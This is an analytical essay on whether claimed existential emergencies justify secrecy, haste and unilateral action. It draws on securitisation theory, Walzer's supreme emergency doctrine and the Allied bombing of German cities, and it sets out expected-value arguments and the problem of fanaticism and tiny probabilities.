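# Secrecy and Unilateral Action Justified by Claimed Existential Emergencies

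## What does the argument from existential emergency say?

People who believe that a catastrophe is close often conclude that they may act in secret, decide quickly and answer to no one until the danger has passed. Rulers have reasoned this way about invasion, rebellion and epidemics, and philosophers and lawyers have argued over it for centuries under names such as necessity and reason of state. The term "emergency argument" here means the inference that a claimed existential emergency permits secrecy, haste or acting alone.

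President George W. Bush gave a version of the argument from existential emergency on 19 March 2003, when he announced the invasion of Iraq. In *Existential Threat as a Casus Belli*, Kucherenko (2023) counts two mentions of danger to the world and one of danger to the United States. Bush also said that fighting overseas now would prevent a fight on American streets later. The United States and its allies invaded without authorisation from the UN Security Council and relied on intelligence that the public mostly could not inspect. They found no stockpiles of the weapons they had cited. Like most real cases, this is only a partial example, because Bush did not claim that anyone faced extinction and he announced the war on television.

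### The terms

An existential emergency is a situation that, according to someone, threatens the survival of humanity, a civilisation or a political community, with little time left to avert the threat. The definition includes false alarms because they can support the same inference as true ones.

Secrecy is intentional concealment. *Bok*, Lee's short page of extracts from the philosopher Sissela Bok, quotes her definition of keeping a secret from someone as intentionally blocking information or evidence from reaching that person. Privacy, by contrast, is protection from unwanted access to one's body, attention or personal information. A patient can claim privacy for a medical file, but a ministry cannot claim it for a concealed weapons programme, because the programme is not the ministry's personal domain and other people's lives may depend on it.

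Bok treats lying as morally different from both. She presumes that a lie is wrong until someone justifies it, but she makes no such presumption about secrets: "Whereas every lie stands in need of justification, all secrets do not." Secrecy therefore seems easier to justify than lying. In practice the difference is smaller, because a concealed programme tends to need a cover story once someone asks about it, unless it is a deep secret, meaning one whose existence outsiders do not suspect.

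Unilateral action is action that seriously affects others and is taken without the agreement of those affected or of others able to act. A coalition can act unilaterally in this sense. Dozens of governments backed the invasion of Iraq, but Iraqis had not agreed to it.

Accountability means being obliged to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. An official who briefs a committee that has no power over him is not accountable to it. The explanation can come after the action, so a need for haste does not by itself excuse anyone from giving one.

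### Seven premises

Speakers rarely state the whole argument. In full it needs something like this:

1. The threat is real, and the outcome would be catastrophic.
2. Little time is left to prevent it.
3. A particular measure would prevent it, or make it much less likely.
4. The measure works only if the actor keeps it secret, takes it fast or takes it alone.
5. Ordinary procedures would fail to deal with the threat.
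6. The actor is competent to judge all this and can be trusted with the power.
7. The harm that the measure does is smaller than the harm that it averts.

Therefore the actor may proceed in secret, in haste or alone.

Any of these seven premises can be false while the others are true. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener gives each premise a 90 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all seven are true is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. A series of steps that each sound plausible can therefore lead to a conclusion that is more likely false than true. Someone who thinks the stakes are enormous may still want to act on much less than even odds.

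People who make this argument mostly emphasize the danger and the deadline. Kucherenko observes that people who believe their existence is at stake act first and postpone their doubts. But even perfect evidence of the danger would not prove the rest of the argument. If Iraq had possessed the weapons, it would still have been an open question whether an invasion was the way to remove them, and whether the UN inspectors then working in the country had really failed. Comparing the harms also requires estimating what would have happened without the war, and Kucherenko asks whether that would have been worse than what did happen.

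The claim that a measure needs secrecy, speed or unilateral action is easily confused with the claim that ordinary procedures would fail, but the two require different evidence. The first depends on the nature of the measure. A surprise attack, for example, can't be announced in advance. The second depends on how institutions would behave and on what counts as failure. A legislature can fail by leaking the plan or taking too long to decide, but an actor who badly wants the measure may also count its rejection as a failure.

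The actor's own competence and trustworthiness get the least attention, perhaps because the person making the argument has trouble doubting them. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes settled the question by assigning it to the sovereign. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) quotes his reasoning that "whosoever has right to the End, has right to the Means". For Hobbes, the sovereign has a right to the end of peace and defence and also judges which means are necessary, so an outsider has no standing to say that the sovereign has misjudged the danger. Without Hobbes's assumption about sovereigns, someone also has to show that the actor is fit to judge.

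### Three permissions

The conclusion bundles three permissions that can come apart. A reason for one of them is often no reason at all for the others.

A government can need secrecy even when it is not hurrying or acting alone. Sudha Setty, a legal scholar who is on the whole critical of official secrecy after September 2001, grants in a post for the American Constitution Society (2017) that national security secrets are often necessary to keep a programme intact, gain a tactical advantage or protect the people who run it. Any of those reasons can apply in the tenth year of a programme that a legislative committee approved after long study. The Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the first atomic bomb, was secret and hurried, but Britain took part in it.

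A government can act quickly without acting secretly or unilaterally. On 8 December 1941, the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt asked Congress in open session to declare war on Japan. Congress has the constitutional power to declare war, and both houses publicly passed the declaration that day.

President Trump's border wall is an example of unilateral action taken openly. *Manufactured Emergencies* (2021) recounts that Trump ordered construction by executive order two years before he turned to emergency powers, and that Congress repeatedly refused to pay for it. He then went ahead on his own authority. The claim of urgency was weak after two years of dispute, and Congress had not been too slow to respond, since it had already refused the money. Opposition leaders in Congress called the move a power grab by a disappointed president.

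Secrecy, speed and acting alone each need their own justification. Someone who asks for secrecy has to say which people must not know and how the measure would fail if they did, because an enemy finding out is a very different risk from a judge finding out. Someone who asks for speed has to show that delay would do more harm than the mistakes it would prevent, and that justification ends once the act is done. Acting alone is the hardest to justify, since the actor has to explain why other people's consent is impossible to get or why their refusal should not count. A short deadline helps justify speed and sometimes acting alone, but it does little to justify continued secrecy after the event.

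### How a claim becomes an accepted emergency

People can accept or reject an emergency argument whether or not its premises are true. Securitisation theory is an attempt to explain how they come to accept one. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard version of the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute that Buzan and Wæver were associated with.

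In Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), the argument begins when a securitising actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that something faces an immediate threat to its survival. The thing under threat, called the referent object, is often the state, but it can be an economy, a religious community or the climate. The actor addresses an audience, which may be the public or a circle of political, military or economic elites. Until the audience agrees, the declaration is only a "securitising move". Once it agrees, the actor can use emergency measures that people would otherwise resist, such as suspending civil rights or going to war.

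This rests on a scale on which Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde place every issue. Governments take no interest in non-political issues and deal with political ones through the usual rules, with budgets and public debate. Securitisation is "the move that takes politics beyond the established rules of the game", and issues can move down the scale as well as up.

The theory builds on the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that some utterances perform an action instead of describing one, as "I do" does at a wedding. For Wæver, an official who uses the word "security" about a development performs such an action, claiming a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. Wæver adds that those in power can easily use the claim for their own ends, and that nobody can quite prevent this. The speaker does not have to represent a state. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen argue in *WHO decides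 on the exception?* that when people come to see an issue as a global threat, an international organisation can acquire the authority to define the emergency and guide the response.

Critical Legal Thinking illustrates the theory with road deaths, which societies accept even though they outnumber deaths from terrorism every year, while terrorism has been used since 2001 to justify mass surveillance and wars. The example shows that a death toll alone does not make an emergency, but it doesn't prove that the fear of terrorism was mistaken, because past deaths are a poor measure of a danger whose worst case lies ahead. Anyone claiming an existential emergency will make the same argument. Securitisation theory cannot settle the dispute, because it studies how claims of danger win acceptance and sets aside whether they are true. Some of its critics want more securitisation in certain cases, especially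 climate change, arguing that the danger is real and that only emergency language will mobilise enough resources.

The theory depends on an audience accepting the claim, and the main objection is that the original version left acceptance vague. The claim must gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, review a decade of complaints on this point and note that Wæver himself concedes the need for a better definition. One proposed test is to look for a change in policy, but policies change by degrees, and nobody has said how large a change would count. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* likewise ranks the audience first among the elements that still need work.

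The Iraq war shows why this matters in practice. In 2003 Tony Blair, the British prime minister, failed to persuade the public but won the vote in Parliament. Balzacq and colleagues, following the political scientist Paul Roe, treat this as a case in which one audience withheld moral support while another gave a formal mandate. McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, asks when the supposed Iraqi weapons became a security threat in the theory's sense, and finds three defensible answers: when Blair described them as an imminent danger, when Parliament voted, or when the troops went in. He also doubts that there is always such a moment. He cites Didier Bigo's account, in which immigration became a security matter largely through the routine work of police and border officials, without a dramatic declaration.

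The objection matters even more when the measure is secret. A leader who argues in public has to persuade the public, but the only audience for a secret measure is the handful of people who know of it, and they may be the leader's subordinates. Balzacq and colleagues use the term "enabling audience" for whoever empowers the actor to proceed, and in a secret programme that audience can already be convinced. Its agreement is acceptance of a sort, but it is weak evidence that the premises are true.

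### Existential for whom?

The word "existential" refers to existence, and speakers can apply it to the existence of very different things.

For humanity, "existential" is literal, because nobody would be left to recover from extinction. States are harder to destroy permanently. Kucherenko uses political scientist Tanisha Fazal's definition, under which a state dies when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Of the fifty dead states on Fazal's list, he counts thirty that exist today. Poland disappeared in the partition of 1795, returned after the First World War, disappeared again in the Second and then returned once more. A regime, meaning the group in power and its way of ruling, is more fragile than either humanity or a state, and its end may be good for most of the people who live under it.

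Kucherenko argues that a threat to the state's existence can come to mean a threat to the regime. He says sovereignty is what makes a state, since territory and population change all the time without ending it. But sovereignty is a claim about who ought to have supreme authority, and different groups have different versions of that claim. In practice, the version held by whoever is in power prevails. A threat to the state's existence then becomes a threat to the ruling party's project, and a lost election is such a threat. By that logic, a party could treat electoral defeat as a greater threat than an epidemic that kills part of the population. He then cites the Russian nuclear doctrine of June 2020, which allowed nuclear use when "the very existence of the state" was in danger, and asks whether an election result would qualify.

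This is a strained reading of the doctrine, because the 2020 text tied that phrase to an attack with conventional weapons, but there is considerable historical support for it as a description of how regimes behave. Wæver writes that in communist Eastern Europe during the Cold War, "order" was linked to the survival of the system and its elites, and governments regarded almost all contact between their societies and the West as potentially dangerous. Western negotiators spent much of the 1970s and 1980s trying to get issues such as human rights treated as ordinary politics, so that the regimes would have less excuse for a crackdown.

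Kucherenko goes too far in concluding that an "existential threat to the state" is a manipulative trope that nobody should use to justify war. Poland was restored in 1945, but by then the occupiers had killed millions of its citizens. Kucherenko himself reports that Ukraine describes its present war as resistance to a genocidal conquest. Michael Walzer's idea of a supreme emergency, a danger so close and so terrible that it may override the rules of war, also covers threats to political communities. Kucherenko's case still supports a narrower demand, that anyone who says a state is about to cease to exist should specify which people would be killed or subjugated and which would merely lose office.

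Without that detail, the seven premises can all look true while the argument fails. The speaker may have quite good evidence of a real threat to a government's hold on power, but then weigh the harm done against the death of a nation, or of everyone.

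## When can a catastrophe suspend ordinary moral rules?

Suppose that a speaker has met this demand and shown that an enemy really is about to kill or enslave a whole people. It does not follow that anything goes. Many moral rules hold even when breaking them would do more good. A surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs. Philosophers call moral views built on such rules deontological. Absolutists think that the rules hold whatever happens. Threshold deontologists think that they hold until keeping them would lead to catastrophe, and then give way. (Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, need no exemption, since they would have weighed the results all along.)

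The best-known threshold view is political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of a supreme emergency, a phrase he borrowed from Winston Churchill. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer used the idea to discuss the deliberate killing of civilians in war, which is far worse than keeping a secret or bypassing a vote. But the reasoning has the same structure, and Walzer spells out limits that people who invoke emergencies tend to leave out.

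### Two conditions and a wager

Walzer requires that the danger be "of an unusual and horrifying kind" and that it be imminent. He develops the first condition in response to Stanley Baldwin, a British prime minister between the wars, who held that people will inevitably take extreme measures if nothing else can save them from death or military defeat. Walzer replies that individuals sometimes accept death rather than kill someone innocent, and that other people often think they had a duty to. Losing a war can mean paying an indemnity or watching one's leaders lose face, but it can also mean the exile or murder of millions. Only the second kind of defeat could justify attacks on the innocent, though every losing government can say that it is desperate. Since wartime leaders so often describe their enemies as monstrous, Walzer recommends "a wary disbelief of wartime rhetoric".

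A horrifying danger that is still far off doesn't meet the supreme emergency standard, because it leaves time to try something else. Bellamy points out in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* that imminence therefore requires both that the danger be present and that it leave leaders no alternative. International lawyers make the same link in the Caroline standard of necessity. But one condition can hold without the other. There may still be a lawful way to prevent a danger that is a week away, and the only way to prevent a distant one may have to start now.

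Even when both conditions hold, the actor cannot know that the measure will work. Walzer describes the decision as wagering a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil". Winning the war would not show that the crime was necessary, since the enemy might have lost anyway. Walzer therefore judges the actor partly on whether he studied the case closely, took the best advice he could find, looked for alternatives, and avoided a hysterical or self-serving view of the danger. Much of the doctrine depends on this passage, and an actor is badly placed to judge whether his own view of the danger is hysterical or self-serving.

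Walzer extends the exemption to a single nation under threat, "though not without hesitation and worry". He thinks leaders may sacrifice themselves to uphold the moral law, but not their countrymen. He does not want the exemption to depend on counting lives, because large nations would then have more rights than small ones. Instead, he argues that people can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but that a world where whole peoples are enslaved or massacred is unbearable. He admits he is not sure he can explain why communities should have a prerogative that individuals lack.

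### Why the actor still does wrong

Walzer thinks that an actor who meets all these requirements still commits a crime. *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* (Primoratz, 2011) traces this view to Walzer's earlier work on "dirty hands", the idea that political leaders sometimes ought to do what is wrong. On this view, a leader who keeps his principles while his community perishes fails in the duties of his office, but if he breaks them he still wrongs his victims and ought to feel guilty. Walzer returned to the subject in *Emergency ethics* (1988), a lecture at the US Air Force Academy. *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent* (Schwenkenbecher, 2009) quotes him as saying that in extremity "a certain utilitarianism reimposes itself", but that the limits on war "never disappear".

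Brian Orend, a philosopher who wrote a book on Walzer's ethics of war, finds this incoherent. He argues that every option in a supreme emergency is wrong, and that terror can at most excuse the actor, as it might excuse a man who grabs a bystander as a shield against a murderer. Primoratz replies that governments don't decide this way. Ministers and generals discuss the mass killing of civilians in committees, with time to weigh the options, and they would send out a colleague who was overcome by terror. The records of the British bombing decision show that the people involved knew what they were choosing. Primoratz prefers to call the situation a serious moral conflict, in which one duty outweighs another and the actor should regret violating the other. Schwenkenbecher argues that killing innocents is morally required, not merely excused, when it is the only way an actor can avert a moral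 disaster.

It matters in practice which of them is right, because an actor who has done wrong owes people an explanation, and perhaps a penalty, while an actor with a full justification may feel he owes nothing. As Bellamy recounts, Walzer approved of the British leadership's refusal to honour Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, at the end of the war. This was weak accountability, since Churchill, who bore more responsibility than Harris, became prime minister again in 1951. But Walzer's insistence on guilt still rules out the claim that an emergency frees someone from having to answer to others.

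### The bombing of German cities

Walzer's own example is the British air campaign, which by his figures killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000. In June 1940 a directive still forbade indiscriminate bombing and told crews to identify and aim at their targets. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, new instructions told Bomber Command simply to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 its orders specified built-up areas as aiming points and expressly excluded dockyards and aircraft factories. The same year Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, proposed working-class housing as the main target and calculated that the raids could leave a third of the German population homeless by 1943.

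Part of the reason was technical. British bombers could operate effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that only about two-thirds of the planes sent out attacked their target. A third of those, or roughly two in nine of all the planes sent, dropped their bombs within five miles of it. With that accuracy, the smallest target the bombers could reasonably aim at was a fairly large city.

Walzer thinks Britain faced a supreme emergency from the summer of 1940, after the defeat of France, to the summer of 1942. Hitler's armies were winning everywhere, and Bomber Command was Britain's only offensive weapon. Walzer supposes, without trying to prove it, that Germany's eventual defeat would have been much less likely without the bombing, and he admits he has no clear notion what the probabilities were. By July 1942 the Soviet army had inflicted enormous losses on the Germans and the United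 States had entered the war. Churchill said that month that these changes had opened other possibilities, but he still recommended bombing Germany "on an ever-increasing scale". Far more German civilians died after the emergency had passed than during it.

The campaign continued partly because Harris now argued that only destroying cities could end the war quickly. By Walzer's standard, this is a much weaker justification than averting a Nazi victory. It also continued because Bomber Command existed and Harris, its chief, wanted to use it. Walzer remarks that Harris sometimes sounds like a bureaucrat defending his office in his memoirs. Meanwhile, navigation improved quickly, so the technical case for aiming at whole cities grew weaker as the raids grew heavier.

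The British public was in a poor position to object. As late as 1944, opinion surveys cited by Walzer found that an overwhelming majority believed the raids were aimed only at military targets. He suspects that people wanted to believe this, since there was plenty of evidence against it by then. The air minister, Sir Archibald Sinclair, had encouraged the belief by telling the House of Commons in 1943 that Bomber Command's targets were always military. Support for reprisal raids also varied by area. In a 1941 poll, about three-quarters of respondents in some barely bombed rural areas of northern England wanted them, compared with 45 per cent in central London.

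Writers who accept the idea of a supreme emergency disagree about when this one ended. Schwenkenbecher notes that the historian Stephen Garrett puts the end no later than February 1942, before the full area offensive began. An earlier essay by Primoratz allows that the emergency may have lasted until the German defeats at El Alamein and Stalingrad the following winter. Even with the archives and decades of hindsight, these scholars differ by about a year. A government at war that wants to use its bomber fleet will probably settle on a late date. Primoratz has since concluded that no argument justifies any part of the campaign.

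Bellamy goes further back and asks why Britain had so few options in 1940. Hugh Trenchard, the first head of the Royal Air Force, had argued for two decades that bombers should attack the enemy nation rather than its army, and the air force had developed accordingly. Another officer, John Slessor, proposed in lectures between 1931 and 1934 that aircraft should attack supply lines and support troops. Bellamy concludes that the supposedly forced choice resulted from the air force's own preferences. This is a good but partial objection to the claim that there was no alternative. Slessor was planning for a British army fighting in Europe, and after Dunkirk there was none. The leaders of 1940 could not change how the air force had developed, but they could still have delayed the offensive until a better moment, which Walzer concedes the ordinary rules of war required.

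### How firm is the threshold?

Any threshold looks arbitrary. If preventing a million deaths would justify killing an innocent person, it is hard to see why preventing 999,999 would not. A defender of thresholds must also explain why consequences can justify the killing at that point if they didn't count before. Schwenkenbecher has a decent answer to this second objection. On a moderate deontological view, consequences always count, but the reason against killing an innocent person is so strong that they almost never outweigh it. The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer, though many useful distinctions have clear cases on both sides and unclear ones in between.

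Walzer's threshold is the destruction of a community, not a number of deaths, and this has odd results. Suppose the only way to save a small nation from a plague were a treatment programme that killed more people than the nation contains. If those deaths were scattered across many countries, no community would disappear, so this threshold would seem to allow the programme. Walzer could reply that he forbids measures that produce "an even worse disaster", but he would then have to say whether to compare disasters by the lives or the communities lost.

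The plague example also shows that Walzer's reasons apply even without an enemy. An epidemic or an asteroid can destroy a community as thoroughly as an army can. Emergency measures would then harm bystanders with no connection to any aggressor. This makes the permission harder to accept, but perhaps it should have been just as hard to accept in the war. Walzer observes that many people took comfort in knowing that the bombs fell on Germans, some of them Nazis. He asks readers to imagine that the wager had required the deliberate slaughter of French civilians instead, and insists that their moral status would have been no different.

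Primoratz objects that Walzer never settles whose disaster counts. He reads the doctrine as covering threats to morality itself, the extermination or enslavement of one or many peoples, and threats to the "survival and freedom" of a political community. Primoratz rejects the threat to morality because he cannot imagine human life without it, and notes that even prisoners and guards in Nazi and Soviet camps went on reasoning morally. He rejects the threat to a political community because a state can lose its independence without its people losing everything decent in their lives. He also rejects enslavement, since slaves can hope for freedom. That leaves extermination, to which he adds the violent expulsion of a people from its land.

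Primoratz's test is much clearer than Walzer's, and it guards against extending an exception meant for nations to regimes. Its distinction between enslavement and expulsion is less convincing, because exiles can also hope to return. The test may also exclude Britain in 1940, as the philosopher Stephen Nathanson has pointed out, since the British themselves did not face extermination. Primoratz accepts this and says that Walzer chose a poor example. A defender of Walzer could answer that Britain was also the main obstacle to the extermination of other peoples, and that a leader may consider their deaths as well.

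Primoratz also rejects the wager. He argues that before killing civilians, an actor must have very strong reasons to believe that the killing will work and that nothing else will. Walzer fears that nobody can meet such a standard in an extreme emergency. But Walzer's version lets the size of the danger make up for weak evidence that the remedy will work, and the people who suffer if that evidence is wrong are not the ones who decided to act on it.

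Neu (2014) also attacks the doctrine in *The supreme emergency of war*. Walzer reserves dirty hands for leaders who kill innocent people intentionally. Neu argues that leaders who merely foresee that they will kill innocent people are already in a supreme emergency, which would make every justifiable war a supreme emergency. Walzer's position depends on the principle of double effect, under which causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible even when aiming at it would be wrong. Walzer adds that soldiers must accept risks to themselves to spare civilians, so a lack of intent to kill civilians does not by itself excuse them. This reply is reasonable for a careful attack on a bridge but much weaker for a night raid on a factory when most of the bombs will fall miles away. Walzer himself says that calling the factory the target would then seem dishonest.

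If the exemption is a general principle, enemies can use it too. Waldron's *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* (2020) raises this possibility and suggests reading Walzer as thinking aloud about what happens when the stakes are so high that the conditions supporting ordinary restraint break down, not as proposing a change to the laws of war. Bellamy gives the example of Serbs in Bosnia and Kosovo, who had reason, from their own perspective, to expect massacre and expulsion if they lost, and could have claimed a supreme emergency while attacking civilians. Bellamy doesn't find the claim very plausible, but thinks Walzer's wording leaves room for it.

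Lund (2011) defends Walzer's doctrine in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, describing it as "tightly cabined". It covers only nations that are fighting a just war, face an imminent and morally disastrous defeat, and have no alternative to the attacks. That would exclude an aggressor, however desperate. Lund also denies that the exemption contradicts Walzer's criticism of utilitarianism, since Walzer never claimed that a single principle governs all of morality.

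Lund is probably right about the text. The worry is how people would use it, because both sides in a war usually believe their cause is just. The philosopher Tony Coady would keep the ban on killing civilians absolute because once states have an exemption, insurgents will claim it, and then perhaps corporations. Primoratz responds by asking whether anyone would tell a people facing extermination, with one means of preventing it, to accept their fate because others might later abuse the precedent. Probably no one would. But a people in that position is rare, and the only historical case Walzer defends continued for almost three years after he thinks it stopped being justified.

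### Declaring the measure in public

Schwenkenbecher tries to make abuse harder by adding conditions. Writing about terrorism, she argues that even a non-state group could be justified in killing innocent people to stop genocide or ethnic cleansing if it met all of them. The measure must be a last resort, and the group must already have appealed for international help. It must also be proportionate, so it may not cause an equal or greater disaster or use more violence than its purpose requires. A group that could save itself from expulsion only by expelling another would fail this test. The group must also publicly declare what it intends to do.

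She takes the last condition from Orend's list but gives her own reason for it. Having to state a plan and its grounds in public forces the actor to stop and reconsider them, which guards against hasty decisions and a lack of political transparency. Read literally, the condition excludes any measure that works only if nobody outside the group knows of it. It therefore rules out deep secrets but might allow shallow ones, because a government can announce that it will take a certain kind of action and why, while concealing the time and place.

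Britain could have met this condition for the bombing of Germany with little military disadvantage, because the Germans already knew what was happening to their cities and a declaration would mostly have informed the British. Other cases are harder. If health officials announce that they will seal off an infected district tomorrow, some residents will leave tonight and take the disease with them. Someone in that position could explain the plan beforehand to a closed body with the power to refuse it, and explain it publicly afterwards. The closed hearing would make him pause, and the later explanation would provide some transparency, but neither fully replaces a declaration. Schwenkenbecher does not offer these substitutes, and anyone who relies on them should admit that he is relaxing her condition.

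### From killing to concealment

If a supreme emergency can permit the killing of civilians, then judged by direct harm alone, it must also permit something as mild as concealment. A weaker rule should give way sooner than a stronger one, and a government that hides a troop movement does not have to show that a nation faces imminent destruction. Human rights treaties similarly let governments derogate from some duties in an emergency but never from the ban on torture. Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, argues that supreme emergency needs no special rules, because the rules for justified violations of rights already cover it. If he is right, the same tests of necessity and proportion should apply to smaller wrongs, with a lower bar.

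Concealment and bypassed procedure are also easier to undo than killing, since a government can open its files and a legislature can vote after the fact. This supports a lower bar for justifying them, but only if the actor undoes them once the danger has passed, and an actor who doesn't has little excuse.

Concealment can stop people from finding out whether the danger is real, and skipping a procedure can remove the people whose job was to ask. Killing civilians does neither by itself, so the comparison fails on this point. Walzer's permission depends on good advice, a search for alternatives and a perception of danger that isn't self-serving. Someone who acts secretly and alone may meet these conditions, but he has fewer ways of discovering that he doesn't, and outsiders have almost none. A secret that does little harm in itself can therefore still carry a large risk that the decision behind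 it is mistaken.

The authority to suspend moral rules doesn't transfer easily to private groups either. For Walzer, a leader's duty to get his hands dirty comes from an office that obliges him to protect a particular people. Primoratz would extend the exemption to an organisation fighting for a stateless people, but it would still have to act on their behalf. A company or a group of scientists that decides to protect humanity has no such office, and the people it proposes to protect include those it would deceive.

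## Do higher stakes make the argument stronger?

People who claim an existential emergency often rely mainly on the size of the danger to persuade others. If everyone might die, a few lies and a bypassed legislature seem trivial. Threshold deontologists hold that a moral rule gives way when enough is at stake, so for them the size of the danger does matter. But once the rule has given way, a larger danger is not obviously a reason to choose a drastic measure over a milder one.

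The usual case for a drastic measure relies on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a threat is real and will kill all eight billion people on Earth, and that a secret programme has a 30 per cent chance of averting it. The programme then saves 0.10 × 0.30 × 8 billion lives in expectation, or 240 million. Hardly any ordinary objection outweighs that many lives. Counting future generations as well can make the number thousands of times larger without changing either probability.

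This calculation leaves out the chance that the programme itself causes a disaster on the same scale. A preventive strike can start the nuclear war that its planners feared. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a system able to push asteroids away from the Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. The calculation also compares the secret programme only with doing nothing, even though an open programme might work too.

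### Why the stakes cancel

Call the loss from the catastrophe L, and the chance that the threat is real p. Let qₛ be the chance that secret action averts a real threat, and rₛ the chance that it causes a comparable disaster, whether or not the threat was real. Let qₒ and rₒ be the same chances for open action. The expected losses are:

- secret action: p(1 − qₛ)L + rₛL
- open action: p(1 − qₒ)L + rₒL

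Secret action is better only if its expected loss is smaller. Dividing by L and rearranging gives:

p(qₛ − qₒ) > rₛ − rₒ

The left side is the extra protection that secrecy provides, and the right side is the extra danger it creates. L cancels out, so the result is the same whether the threat would kill a million people or everyone.

Take the programme above, and suppose that an open version has a 20 per cent chance of averting the threat instead of 30. Secrecy then adds 0.10 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.01 of protection. It is worth having only if it adds less than one percentage point to the risk of a comparable disaster. If it adds two points, secrecy saves 80 million lives in expectation and costs 160 million. Making the stakes a thousand times larger makes this net loss a thousand times larger too. (The sum counts the loss twice if both disasters happen, and a world can end only once. Correcting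 for that raises the limit slightly, to about 1.08 percentage points if the open version carries no risk of its own.)

Doubt about the threat affects the two sides of the inequality differently. Secrecy protects people only if the threat is real, but a secret programme can go wrong even if the alarm was false. If p falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the margin falls from one percentage point to a tenth of a point. I doubt anyone could estimate the dangers of an untried programme that precisely, especially when secrecy excludes the people most likely to notice a mistake.

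If no open alternative exists, qₒ and rₒ are both zero, the stakes still cancel, and the condition becomes pqₛ > rₛ. In the example, the programme then meets the condition if its risk is below three percentage points.

### When size does count

The cancellation depends on the two disasters being equally bad. If the measure can cause only a smaller disaster, with loss D, the condition becomes p(qₛ − qₒ)L > (rₛ − rₒ)D, and a larger L makes the argument stronger. Suppose the threat is extinction and the worst the secret programme can do is start a war that kills 80 million people. If the programme cuts the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it saves 80 million lives in expectation, as many as would be lost if it made the war certain.

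This is the best case for the emergency argument, and some real choices may resemble it. But the actor has to show that the smaller disaster won't grow into the larger one. Nobody who attacks a nuclear power can guarantee that the war will end at 80 million deaths, and a 1% chance that it leads to extinction would cancel the whole gain. The comparison can also favor inaction, since a permanent worldwide tyranny might be worse than the war its founders wanted to prevent.

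A plan's ordinary drawbacks, such as expense, broken promises and lost privacy, don't grow with the threat, so they matter less in comparison as the stakes rise. Higher stakes can therefore overcome the objection that a plan is expensive or dishonest, at least for a consequentialist, but not the objection that it might backfire on the same scale as the threat. They also justify more effort to find out whether the threat is real and whether the plan would work, unless the delay would do more harm than the information is worth.

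### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If large stakes can outweigh any ordinary harm, they can seem to outweigh any doubt as well. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, so the mugger names larger and larger rewards until handing over the wallet has a positive expected value. Someone who claims an emergency can likewise answer each doubt about the evidence by describing a worse catastrophe.

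Philosophers call a view fanatical if it implies that some tiny chance of a large enough good is always better than a modest good for certain. Harris, summarizing Hayden Wilkinson's work on the subject, gives the example of a donor with £1,500. The donor can buy mosquito nets that will very likely save a life, or support a brain-simulation project that is probably physically impossible but has a very high expected value. Most people would buy the nets, but it is surprisingly hard to justify that choice without accepting something equally odd.

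Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, illustrate the difficulty with a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1 per cent, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 trades, the person dies that night, holding a ticket that offered 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of life but had less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working.

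They prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- A timid theory sometimes refuses to accept a slightly lower probability of a payoff, however much larger the payoff becomes.
- A reckless theory will give up any sure payoff for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.
- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

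The proof has the same structure as the story. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight cut in its probability. A chain of gambles, each better than the one before, can therefore run from a certain payoff down to a payoff with any probability above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the certain payoff, so the theory is reckless.

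The same trilemma holds for losses, which are what matter in an emergency. A person who is reckless about losses will accept a great deal of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger amount. A timid person will sometimes refuse a slightly higher chance of suffering even when there would be far less of it. One defense of timidity is that value has a limit, so beyond some point more of it hardly counts. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially hard to believe about bad things, since another year of misery doesn't seem less bad because many others came before it.

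*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) grants that fanaticism looks unreasonable but argues that rejecting it is worse. Someone who rejects it must decline attractive trades like the devil's early ones, and must let the ranking of options depend on remote events that nobody can now affect, including events in ancient Egypt. This bizarre-sounding dependence can follow from a limit on total value. If past lives count towards the limit, what happened to the Egyptians affects how much a life saved today is worth.

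Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) reaches a similar result from other premises, including the principle that any outcome could be made better or worse. Tarsney concedes that the intuition against fanaticism is powerful, and that a positive case for even a weak form of fanaticism needs more contentious assumptions. But Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness conflicts with some very plausible principles about when one option is better than another, and that it makes any chance of an infinite payoff outweigh every finite one. They consider both timidity and recklessness implausible for many kinds of goods. Another approach is to ignore very small probabilities altogether. A summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* notes that this protects against Pascal's mugging. However, this approach requires deciding which probabilities are small enough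 to ignore.

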